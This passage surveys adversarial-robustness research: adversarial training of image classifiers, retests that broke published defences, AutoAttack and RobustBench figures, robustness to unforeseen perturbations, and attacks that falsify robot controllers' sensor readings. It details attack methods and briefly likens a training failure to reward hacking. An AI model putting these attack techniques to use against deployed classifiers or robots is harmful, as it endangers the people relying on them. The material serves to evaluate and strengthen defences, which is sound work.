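MNIST may be an unusually easy case. The first layer of the robust MNIST network had learned to produce just a few copies of the image with faint pixels set to zero, which removes small changes to the background. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports that rounding every pixel to black or white gives similar robustness on MNIST without any adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues also built networks by hand using the tricks theirs had learned, but PGD fooled these on every test image. No such shortcut exists for photographs, so the CIFAR-10 figures are probably a better guide to other tasks.

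### What weak training attacks do

Training against FGSM costs much less than training against PGD. Mądry and colleagues compared the two on the wide CIFAR-10 network, again with accuracy in percent:

| Trained on | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| FGSM images | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD images | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

PGD training gave some protection against FGSM, but FGSM training gave none against PGD. The FGSM-trained network classified FGSM images more accurately than unmodified ones, which suggests the attack was not working properly.

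Another of their experiments supports this. They computed FGSM images on an ordinary network and tested both defended networks on them. The FGSM-trained network classified only 53.7% correctly, and the PGD-trained one 85.6%. The 95.1% in the table therefore reflects how weak FGSM becomes against a network trained on it, and is a poor measure of how well that network handles altered images in general.

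Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues explain that training against a one-step attack can lower the training loss either by making the network robust or by making its loss curve so sharply near each image that the slope there is a poor guide for the attack. They compared a one-step attack with a many-step one on a large photograph classifier. On the ordinary version, the one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that the many-step attack did. After one-step training it achieved only 7%, and the two attacks' changes to the image had almost nothing in common. They liken this failure to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective without doing what its designers wanted.

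To fix this, they added training images altered using other, fixed networks, whose attacks the network in training can't weaken. One of the resulting models won the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see inside the models. But by 2020, better methods of transferring attacks from other networks had cut the accuracy of their most robust model to 22%, with pixel changes limited to 16/255. The training images were fixed attacks in the sense used earlier, while attackers kept improving their methods.

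It would be easy to conclude that one-step training never works. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that it often does if the step begins from a random point in the allowed set. They tested each CIFAR-10 network with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts:

| Training attack | No attack (%) | PGD (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12 |
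| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12 |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 | 69 |

A slightly larger step helped, but a step of 16/255 destroyed all the robustness. Wong and colleagues call this collapse catastrophic overfitting. The network in the 16/255 run was robust before it collapsed, and stopping early would have kept 40.38% robust accuracy. Accuracy on untouched images does not reveal the failure, and is highest for one of the collapsed networks. Designers can detect the collapse only by testing with a stronger attack than the one used in training.

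*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that the collapse still happens occasionally with the settings that Wong and colleagues recommend. It argues that the random start mainly helps a collapsing network recover. Training also succeeded when the researchers removed the random start but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to a gradual drift in the network's weights that the training loss does not reflect.

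These results refine the strength condition. An attack that takes little compute can be good enough for training as long as it stays close to the worst case as the network changes. One-step training fails because the network can lower its training loss by making the attack less effective.

### Retesting published defences

PGD training was one of many proposals for protecting image classifiers, and three retests showed fairly clearly how the others compared. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that hardly any designers in 2017 tested their defences against attacks aimed at the defence itself, and estimates that about a third did so by 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

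In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, where the slope of the loss is missing, random or numerically useless. The researchers replaced the parts that obscured the slope with smooth approximations when calculating it, or averaged over the randomness. This broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The four that relied on obfuscated gradients on CIFAR-10 kept between 0% and 9% accuracy when used alone.

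The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not obfuscate gradients. It kept 47% accuracy under attack, and the retest did not invalidate its designers' claims. The other defence, a related method that needs less computation, trained partly on images made to fool an earlier network. It kept 15% accuracy at about half the usual pixel limit.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of obfuscation, such as a one-step attack succeeding more often than a many-step one, or an attack with no pixel limit sometimes failing. The list is useful but incomplete. The FGSM-trained network would not have shown the first sign, because it withstood its one-step attack and failed completely under PGD.

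In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues retested thirteen defences, and all of them lost much of their claimed accuracy, even though most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. The attacks that worked were usually simpler than the designers' own. Selective reporting doesn't explain the result, because the retesters picked defences that illustrated different ideas and reported every one they picked. Nasr and colleagues found much the same with language-model defences in 2025.

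Several of the thirteen defences combined a new idea with adversarial training, and two of these were less robust than adversarial training alone. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest signals in each layer of the network, so that tiny changes to the image change the output abruptly. Its designers reported 50.0% robust accuracy with adversarial training, but the retesters reduced this to 0.16% by averaging slopes over many nearby images. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. The retesters reduced its accuracy from about 50% to 32%, while plain adversarial training of the same kind of network gives over 40%.

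The retesters' explanation is that the new component also weakened the attack used in training, at least in ME-Net's case, so the network was trained on images that were far from the worst case. Training with FGSM failed in the same way, but here the problem came from a component the designers had added.

A third defence, Mixup Inference, blends each image with others before classifying it. It appeared to raise an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack from 42.5% to about 57%. A better attack cut this accuracy to 43.9%, so almost all of the remaining protection came from the network's adversarial training.

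### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Mądry co-wrote the 2020 retest, but other researchers have checked the PGD-trained networks too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that would work on any defence without hand-tuning. They had found that ordinary PGD tends to stall because its step size is fixed, and that it usually maximises a loss whose slope rounds to zero when the network is extremely confident. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can therefore stop PGD from working, even though it leaves every decision unchanged.

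AutoAttack is a test that runs four attacks and counts the defence as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the network's output scores. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the classification. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the output scores, so obfuscated gradients don't affect it.

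Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. One CIFAR-10 model fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, and an MNIST model fell from 64.25% to zero. Using a variety of attacks was important. On another CIFAR-10 model, PGD with the usual loss left 89.48% accuracy, while AutoAttack's full set of attacks left none.

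AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the PGD-trained networks only slightly below the reported figures. The networks of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.8% in their own tests, and 88.50% on MNIST, compared with 89.3%. As far as anyone has since found, their restarts had given a good estimate of the damage. On MNIST, though, the most effective of the four attacks was Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so falls outside their conjecture about first-order attacks. The network that Wong and colleagues trained with a one-step attack also held up fairly well, with 43.21% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

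Researchers disagree about how far to trust AutoAttack, a standard test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls it the benchmark widely considered most reliable. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues insist that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because someone can always build a weak defence that happens to stop a given attack. AutoAttack computes its changes on the defended network, but its method stays the same for every defence. Croce and Hein, who created it, describe it as a minimum test. It seems most trustworthy for plain adversarially trained networks, which contain nothing designed to hinder an attack, and least trustworthy for defences with unusual components.

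RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and its maintainers invite stronger evaluations where a score looks too high. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) reports that the best of the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 limit, all from 2024 or earlier, scores 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on untouched images. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 70.69% for a leading model from 2023. The best model's robust accuracy is about 31 points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network, and Croce and Hein credit some of the early gains to extra training data. Changes that a person would hardly notice still fool the best model on about 18% of the test images, in addition to the 6.4% that it gets wrong without an attack.

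All of these figures apply only to the pixel limit used in training, and robustness to other kinds of change is a separate matter.

### The cost on untouched images

PGD training lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by 7.9 points, from 95.2% to 87.3%. Bunzel measured this drop for 186 models on RobustBench, using several baselines, and the next table gives the averages in percentage points. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes.

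| Image collection and pixel limit | Against the best ordinary model | Against a similar network with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The right-hand column is the fairer measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary models often use better designs or more data. It is still approximate, since about half the comparisons use a related network instead of the same one. Only two robust models beat their matched baselines, each by about 0.4 points. The leading CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 points behind the best ordinary one.

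Based on Mądry and colleagues' figures, the PGD-trained network classifies more images correctly than the ordinary one once PGD attacks make up about 16% of inputs. The break-even point is about 7% for the leading RobustBench model, compared with an ordinary classifier that is 99.5% accurate but always fails under attack. Many classifiers probably face fewer attacks than that, although a single successful attack may matter far more than an ordinary mistake.

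Researchers still dispute whether making a classifier robust must reduce its accuracy on unaltered images. An invented example supports the view that it must. Suppose an image has one bold feature that identifies its class 90% of the time, and 100 faint ones that each lean slightly towards the right class. The average of the faint features might identify the class 99.9% of the time, so ordinary training will rely on them. But an attacker who can shift each one slightly can reverse that average and make the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A robust classifier must ignore the faint features, which limits its accuracy to 90%. Better training can't recover the difference, because the faint features are both informative and easy to change.

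However, people can recognise a photograph just as well after such small changes. Some way of classifying these images must therefore be both accurate and robust, which suggests that much of the loss in accuracy comes from present-day networks, data and training methods. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Robust Alignment*. They found that varying the strength of the attack on training images close to the boundary between two classes hardly affected robustness. Attacking those images at full strength may therefore sacrifice accuracy for very little added robustness.

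For simple linear classifiers, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues calculate in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* how the trade-off between accuracy and robustness depends on how the attacker's allowed changes line up with the informative directions in the data. Their result suggests that the accuracy loss should differ from task to task, and Bunzel's figures fit this. CIFAR-100 has the same image size and pixel limit as CIFAR-10, but its finer distinctions between classes more than double the loss. The gap has narrowed over time, so at least part of it was avoidable, but robust models from the most recent year still trail the best ordinary ones by more than 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNet.

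## Image classifiers facing kinds of change absent from training

A real-world attacker need not keep to the pixel limit used in training and can also warp the image, tint it or add fog. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) models such an attacker as one who can make every change allowed in training and others. The coverage condition then fails, so the worst-case bound no longer applies. The classifier may still label the altered images correctly, but only experiments can show whether it does.

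### Three measures of change

Researchers usually limit a change δ by one of three measures. L∞ is the largest change to any single colour value, max|δᵢ|, and underlies all the pixel limits mentioned so far. L2 is the Euclidean distance between the two images, √(Σδᵢ²), and L1 is the total change, Σ|δᵢ|. Here are three invented changes to the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image:

| Change | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
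|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8 | 8 | 443 | 24,576 |
| One value moves by 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A pattern of thin black and white stripes slides sideways by one pixel | 255 | 14,134 | 783,360 |

A common L2 limit for these images is 127.5, usually written as 0.5 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The first change is within the usual L∞ limit of 8 but is more than three times the L2 limit. The second is within the L2 limit but is more than twelve times the L∞ limit.

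A guarantee under one measure implies only a small guarantee under another. No single value can change by more than the Euclidean distance, so a classifier that withstands every L∞ change up to 8 also withstands every L2 change up to 8, about a sixteenth of the usual L2 limit of 127.5. Conversely, changing all 3,072 values by *c* gives a Euclidean distance of about 55.4*c*, so a perfect guarantee at the L2 limit covers L∞ changes only up to 127.5/55.4 ≈ 2.3.

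Each stripe is one pixel wide, so sliding the pattern by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. All three measures reach their maximum, yet a person would see the same stripes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a limit on such measures as a threat model, not as a complete theory of which images look alike.

Other kinds of change need their own limits. An elastic attack gives each pixel the colour of a nearby point, and the limit is how far away that point may be. A JPEG attack alters the numbers JPEG uses to store a compressed picture. A fog attack adjusts the settings of a program that draws fog. The attacker still follows the slope of the loss, as in PGD, but searches over warps or fog patterns instead of pixel values.

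### Where robustness carried over

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, on 100 classes of ImageNet, each against a single attack. They used 32 attacks, made up of L∞, L2, L1, JPEG and elastic attacks at six or seven sizes each, and tested every network against every attack. The L2-trained networks did slightly worse than the L∞-trained ones against L∞ attacks and better against everything else. Robustness to elastic attacks, which warp the image, transferred poorly to other attacks. Training against elastic attacks of size 4 or more generally improved accuracy against strong elastic attacks but reduced it against all the other kinds.

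*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), by the same team, introduced a test made of attacks that designers are not supposed to train on. One motivating case was online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier adverts. The team trained 48 networks against eight kinds of attack and gave each network a score for each kind. The score adds up the network's accuracy at six attack sizes and expresses the total as a percentage of the best that direct training against that attack achieved, so 100 means as good as direct training. In the next table, the first column gives ordinary accuracy in percent, and the last column averages the scores for six kinds of attack: L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise, which covers the image in ripples.

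| Training attack and size | No attack | L∞ score | L2 score | Six unforeseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

(The L2 sizes are large because these images have about 150,000 colour values.)

L2 training more than tripled the average score on the unforeseen kinds, to 50.7. It helped substantially against elastic, snow and Gabor attacks, which have little in common with L2 changes, but not against fog. The average was still well below the scores from direct training, which were above 80 on every kind and often above 90.

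In the table, networks trained on elastic attacks of sizes 2, 4 and 8 scored 37, 36 and 31 against L∞ attacks, while an ordinary network scored 7.3. Training on larger elastic attacks therefore seems to have reduced L∞ robustness only in comparison with training on smaller ones.

### Whether a stronger attack of one kind prepares a model for others

Training a network against strong attacks also protects it against weaker attacks under the same measure, because the weaker attacks are a subset of the stronger ones, but a designer cannot assume the same for weaker attacks of other kinds. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at L∞ limits from 0 to 8 and tested each at every limit. The network trained at 8 kept 43.1% accuracy under attacks of size 8, 65.7% at size 4 and 80.3% at size 1. The network trained at 1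 did better at size 1, with 86.8%, but fell to 20.5% at size 8. Hou and Liu describe this as poor generalisation between sizes, which is fair for networks trained on weak attacks, but the network trained at 8 lost only 6.5 points at size 1 and nothing at size 4.

One remedy is a network that takes the expected attack size as an extra input. On CIFAR-10, it roughly matched or beat the networks specialised for each size. A defender has to guess the size in use, though the network reportedly also copes with wrong guesses.

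It is not obvious when one kind of attack is weaker than another, since a warp and a change of brightness share no unit. Kang and colleagues' scores provide a rough common scale, on which stronger L∞ training helps against unforeseen kinds only up to a point. Moderate L∞ training raised the score on unforeseen kinds from 14.0 to 42.3. Increasing the size of the training attacks from 4 to 32 then raised the L∞ score from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the score on unforeseen kinds to 31.8. A designer who tested only with L∞ attacks would have thought the stronger training was an improvement. Small test attacks can also mislead. One L2-trained network appeared to resist elastic attacks well until the researchers increased the size of the warps.

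A 2023 revision of the test, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, includes nineteen kinds of attack and reports plain accuracy averaged over eight of them. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet averaged 1.6%, one trained against L∞ attacks 10.0%, and one trained against L2 attacks 13.9%. ConvNeXt, a more modern network, kept 58.0% accuracy under L∞ attack when trained against such attacks, but only 2.5% under an attack that overlays coloured polygons. A larger ConvNeXt with no training against attacks scored zero under L∞ attack but averaged 19.2% on the eight kinds, ahead of both adversarially trained ResNet-50s. These networks differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, but it suggests that using a better ordinary network can improve accuracy under unforeseen attacks as much as training against a stronger attack.

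### Training on several kinds at once

Designers can add the other kinds of change to training. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) compares two ways of doing this. In both, the designer attacks each training image with every kind of change. Under the "max" rule, the designer then trains only on the altered version with the highest loss, while under the "avg" rule, the designer trains on all of the versions. The max rule is worst-case training over the union of the sets of allowed changes, and the avg rule suits a designer who expects to meet each kind equally often.

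The CIFAR-10 networks were trained with an L∞ limit of 4 and an L1 limit of 2,000. Union accuracy is the share of images that survive both attacks. All accuracy figures are percentages.

| Trained on | Union accuracy | Average of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ only | 16.4 | 44.9 |
| L1 only | 53.1 | 60.0 |
| Both, avg rule | 59.4 | 62.5 |
| Both, max rule | 61.1 | 64.1 |
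| Best possible without a trade-off | 66.2 | 68.6 |

The last row gives the result for a hypothetical single network that matches each specialist on its own attack. The max rule came within about 5 points of that result. L1 training protected well against L∞ attacks, but L∞ training protected poorly against L1 attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that defending against one kind of change can unavoidably conflict with defending against another. Their proof uses data like the earlier example with one bold feature and many faint ones. Suppose the bold feature is usually +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, while each of 10,000 noisy faint features averages +0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs. An L∞ attacker who can move every feature by 0.04 makes a cat's faint features look like a dog's but barely affects the bold one. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 flips a dog's bold feature to +1 but leaves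 the faint ones alone. The altered cat and the altered dog now both have a catlike bold feature and doglike faint ones, so no classifier can get both right. Any classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, the same as if it always answered "cat".

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only about 5 points, so the problem is evidently less severe for real photographs. The loss was larger on MNIST, where separate networks resisted L∞, L2 and L1 attacks well, but a network trained on all three kept only about half of its accuracy. Part of the problem was that the network learned to set faint pixels to zero, as described in the previous section. This does stop small L∞ changes. An L1 or L2 attacker can still push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so gradient-based attacks fail to discover these changes. Training on those attacks therefore taught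 the network little, and attacks that don't use gradients broke it. The strength condition was not met, as with FGSM training.

Training a classifier on two kinds of change does not train it on their combinations. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker combine L∞ changes with rotations and shifts, using a fraction of the L∞ limit and the remaining fraction of the limit on rotations and shifts. Against networks trained on both kinds by the max rule, this cut accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Combining L∞ and L1 changes caused a much smaller further drop.

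Training on several kinds of change also takes more computation, in proportion to the number of kinds, and may not help against kinds left out of training. In Kang and colleagues' test, training on L∞ and L2 attacks together took twice as much computation as training on L2 attacks alone, and raised the best score on unforeseen kinds only from 50.7 to 50.9.

### Adding attacks as they appear

Designers can't train a network against an attack that nobody has invented yet. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a network against one known attack, then updating it whenever a new one appears. Each update is a round of further training, called fine-tuning, with 10 passes through the data instead of the initial 100. The main danger is that the network loses robustness to earlier attacks. Fine-tuning an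 L2-robust CIFAR-10 network on a warping attack alone reduced its accuracy under L2 attack from 69.7% to 45.5%.

To reduce forgetting, they add a penalty, or regulariser, to the training loss:

λ · E[max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂],

where h(x) is the network's list of output scores, one for each class, x′ ranges over the altered versions of image *x* that the attack allows, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The network pays for any movement in its scores under attack, even if its answer stays correct.

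Suppose one attack moves the scores by at most r₁ on average and another by at most r₂, and the loss changes by at most M for each unit of movement. The losses under the two attacks then differ by at most M(r₁ + r₂), apart from sampling error. A network whose scores move little under both attacks should therefore do about equally well against them. But training reduces the movement only under known attacks, and the theorem does not guarantee that r₂ is small for a new one.

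In practice, some of the stability did carry over. The next table gives the accuracy of two networks trained only against L2 attacks, in percent:

| | No attack | L2 | Warping | L∞ | Recolouring | Union of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 91.2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| With the penalty | 89.4 | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 31.3 |

The gain against warping is striking, but Dai and colleagues used AutoAttack only for the L2 and L∞ columns. They tested warping and recolouring with 20-step gradient attacks, so a penalty that made those attacks harder to optimise would also appear to improve robustness.

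They then introduced warping, L∞ and recolouring attacks in turn. The following table compares the final networks and gives total training time in hours. "Error-weighted" refers to a rule from Croce and Hein that picks one kind of attack for each batch of images, favouring the kinds that currently cause the most errors.

| Method | Average accuracy | Union accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch on all four, max rule | 54.2 | 37.4 | 61.1 |
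| From scratch on all four, random choice | 54.3 | 30.8 | 13.2 |
| Fine-tuning, max rule, no penalty | 57.7 | 36.0 | 26.8 |
| Fine-tuning, error-weighted, no penalty | 54.4 | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| Fine-tuning, error-weighted, with penalty | 58.9 | 34.9 | 26.9 |

The penalty raised union accuracy by 5.5 points under the error-weighted rule, but fine-tuning by the max rule without the penalty did slightly better in the same total time. The stronger case for the penalty is that it helps against attacks absent from training. When the network had been trained on only L2 and warping attacks, its accuracy under recolouring reached up to 70.9% with the penalty, compared with 51.1% for the best method without it. Updates were also quicker, with the last taking 3.4 hours instead of 8.5 under the max rule.

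The penalty's effect depends on when it is applied. Penalising movement under random noise, which takes less computation, helped during initial training but often hurt during fine-tuning. On two other image datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, training from scratch still beat fine-tuning.

*Auto-ART* objects that continual training does not guarantee protection against attacks it did not cover, and that Dai and colleagues chose their tests from a fixed list. A wider test by Dai and colleagues supports the objection. Against twelve kinds of attack, the penalty raised the union accuracy of an L2-trained network from 0.1% to 5.9%, so an attacker free to choose among the twelve would still nearly always succeed. *Learning to Verify* (2026) also warns against drawing conclusions from a single kind of change.

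Later work mostly tries to reduce forgetting or computation. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) adds a small routing component for each new attack, which selects from a shared pool of specialised modules. After training against seven attacks in sequence on ImageNet, the system kept between 60.7% and 64.1% accuracy against each, about 5 to 8 points more than the best earlier method tested. However, most of the seven attacks search for small pixel changes in different ways, so the result is better evidence about forgetting than about new kinds of change.

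*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) covers 21 attacks, including fog, blur and several kinds of warping. The researchers fine-tuned an L∞-robust CIFAR-10 network on individual attacks. Training on pixel changes measured by L∞, L2 or L1 improved robustness to most of the other attacks, but training on most of those others reduced robustness to the pixel changes. This suggests that a designer who can train against only one kind of attack should choose pixel changes, and that adding fog or blur later may undo some of the protection.

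Their method trains on one attack at a time and picks the next according to how much each has recently lowered the losses, while occasionally trying neglected attacks. Fine-tuning this way raised average accuracy under attack from 33.5% to 51.8%. A method that computed all 21 attacks at every step reached 52.1% but took about twenty times as long. Choosing attacks at random reached 51.4%, which differs from 51.8% by no more than the variation between runs, so nearly all of the improvement came from including more kinds of attack in training.

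## Robot controllers with falsified sensor readings

A robot controller acts hundreds of times in a row, and each action affects what happens next, whereas an image classifier handles each picture separately. An attacker who falsifies the controller's sensor readings can therefore plan ahead and lead the robot, step by step, to a point where one more small error does great damage.

Designers often train such controllers by reinforcement learning. At each step the controller receives the state *s*, such as the robot's joint angles and speeds, takes an action *a* according to its policy π(a|s) and earns a reward. The controller starts out acting roughly at random, and the training algorithm gradually raises the probability of actions that led to more reward. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the controller's score is its total reward over the episode. Most of the results below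 use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard training algorithm.

Most of the experiments use four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, Ant has four, and HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner. The robots earn reward mainly by moving forward, so one that moves backwards can get a negative score. Scores for different robots are not comparable.

### False readings and true states

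*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) describes the setting that most later work uses. The attacker sees the true state *s* and shows the controller a false state ŝ from an allowed set B(s). The controller chooses its action from ŝ, but the robot's next state depends on that action and the true state *s*. The usual limit on the error in each reading is 0.075 on Hopper, 0.05 on Walker2d, and 0.15 on HalfCheetah and Ant.

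A controller can be vulnerable to false sensor readings even if it contains no neural network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, calculated the best move for every cell of a small grid with a target and several traps. Their controller always reached the target until an attacker began reporting neighbouring cells instead of the true one, after which it repeatedly walked into a trap. A controller that remembered its earlier readings and moves got a nearly perfect score against the same attacker. Memory helps because a series of false readings reveals more about the robot's true position than a single one, which may look plausible.

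### Learning to attack

Many early attacks treated each step separately, for instance by choosing the false reading that changed the controller's action the most. Zhang and colleagues instead trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, in a method now called SA-RL. Once the controller is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Its action is the false state ŝ, its reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed, and the robot moves to state *s′* with probability

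T̂(s′|s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) T(s′|s, a).

A defender facing a fixed attacker can average over the attacker's behaviour and treat it as part of the environment. The SA-RL attack treats a fixed controller the same way. It is adaptive in both senses, because it responds to the state at every step and trains against the finished controller. It has to run the controller many times but doesn't need its weights.

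On Ant, an ordinary PPO controller scored 5,687 without an attack and 5,261 with random errors in its sensor readings. The SA-RL attack cut its score to −872 by making the robot walk the wrong way.

Zhang and colleagues then used the same attacker for training. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), repeats two steps:

1. Hold the attacker fixed and train the controller against it for a round.
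2. Hold the controller fixed and train the attacker against it for a round.

ATLA training resembles training an image classifier on PGD images, but PGD computes new perturbations for every batch. The ATLA attacker is a neural network that improves a little each round, so it can lag behind the controller.

ATLA alone gave Ant little protection, and the most damaging of six kinds of attack cut its score to 33. Adding memory raised that worst score to 716. Adding a penalty for sharp changes in action after small changes in the readings raised it further, to 3,765. The penalty without ATLA gave a worst score of 2,511, so it probably accounts for much of the improvement. Later comparisons use the version with both additions.

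An earlier method that trained against a simpler, weaker attack did worse still. Its Hopper controller had a worst score of 291, compared with 636 for an ordinary controller. But *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that errors compound over an episode, and that an overly aggressive attack can make the task impossible, leaving the controller with nothing to learn from.

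### A more efficient search

An SA-RL attacker has to choose a false value for each of Ant's 111 sensor readings. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces PA-AD, an attack that divides this task between a "director" and an "actor". The director uses reinforcement learning to learn which way to push the controller's action, and the actor calculates the false readings that push it furthest in that direction. Because Ant has only eight motors, the director has far less to learn than an SA-RL attacker. The actor needs the controller's weights, which a designer has but an outside attacker may not.

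Sun and colleagues proved that an optimal director would produce the most damaging attack possible. An optimal SA-RL attacker would too, so the two methods differ mainly in how close training gets to that optimum. The difference is greatest when the readings are images. In the video game Pong, PA-AD cut an ordinary player's score from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum. With the same amount of training, SA-RL cut it only to 20.

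PA-ATLA is alternating training with a PA-AD attacker in place of SA-RL.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Training an attacker alongside the controller roughly doubles the work. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoid this with a method called WocaR, which estimates the damage directly. For each state, they calculate the set A_adv(s) of all actions that some allowed false reading could trick the controller into taking. The worst-case value Q of taking action *a* in state *s* then satisfies

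Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a) + γ min Q(s′, a′)], with a′ ranging over A_adv(s′).

Here R is the immediate reward and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. For the next step, this equation uses the worst action an attacker could cause, whereas an ordinary version would use the controller's intended action.

Computing A_adv exactly is too hard when the controller is a neural network, so Liang and colleagues pass a range of readings through the network and calculate limits on its output. Suppose an attacker can change a true reading of 1.00 to anything from 0.95 to 1.05, and the network's motor commands for those readings range from 0.25 to 0.40. The calculation might give limits of 0.20 and 0.50. This estimate is cautious because it includes some commands that no attacker could cause.

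In theory, WocaR's equation puts a lower bound on the controller's score under attack, which no attack found by search can do. In practice, another neural network learns Q from experience, and its estimates follow the trend of the real worst scores but are not guaranteed bounds on them. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) is part of a line of work seeking guarantees on a controller's performance.

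WocaR trains the controller to raise both its ordinary and its worst-case value, with an adjustable weight on the worst case. It also penalises sharp changes of action, most heavily in states where a wrong action would do serious harm. On Hopper, training took 2.3 hours, compared with 5.6 for ATLA and 5.2 for PA-ATLA.

### Scores on four simulated robots

The next table gives average scores and standard deviations from Liu and colleagues, along with scores for ordinary PPO controllers from Zhang and colleagues and from Sun and colleagues. Robust Sarsa is an older attack that learns which actions lead to little reward and pushes the controller towards them.

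| Robot and training | No attack | Random errors | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hopper**, ordinary | 3,167 ± 542 | 2,101 ± 793 | 794 ± 238 | 636 ± 9 | 160 ± 136 |
| ATLA | 3,291 ± 600 | 3,165 ± 576 | 2,244 ± 618 | 1,772 ± 802 | 1,232 ± 350 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,449 ± 237 | 3,325 ± 239 | 3,002 ± 329 | 1,529 ± 284 | 2,521 ± 325 |
| WocaR | 3,616 ± 99 | 3,633 ± 30 | 3,277 ± 159 | 2,390 ± 145 | 2,579 ± 229 |
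| **Walker2d**, ordinary | 4,472 ± 635 | 3,007 ± 1,200 | 1,336 ± 654 | 1,086 ± 516 | 804 ± 130 |
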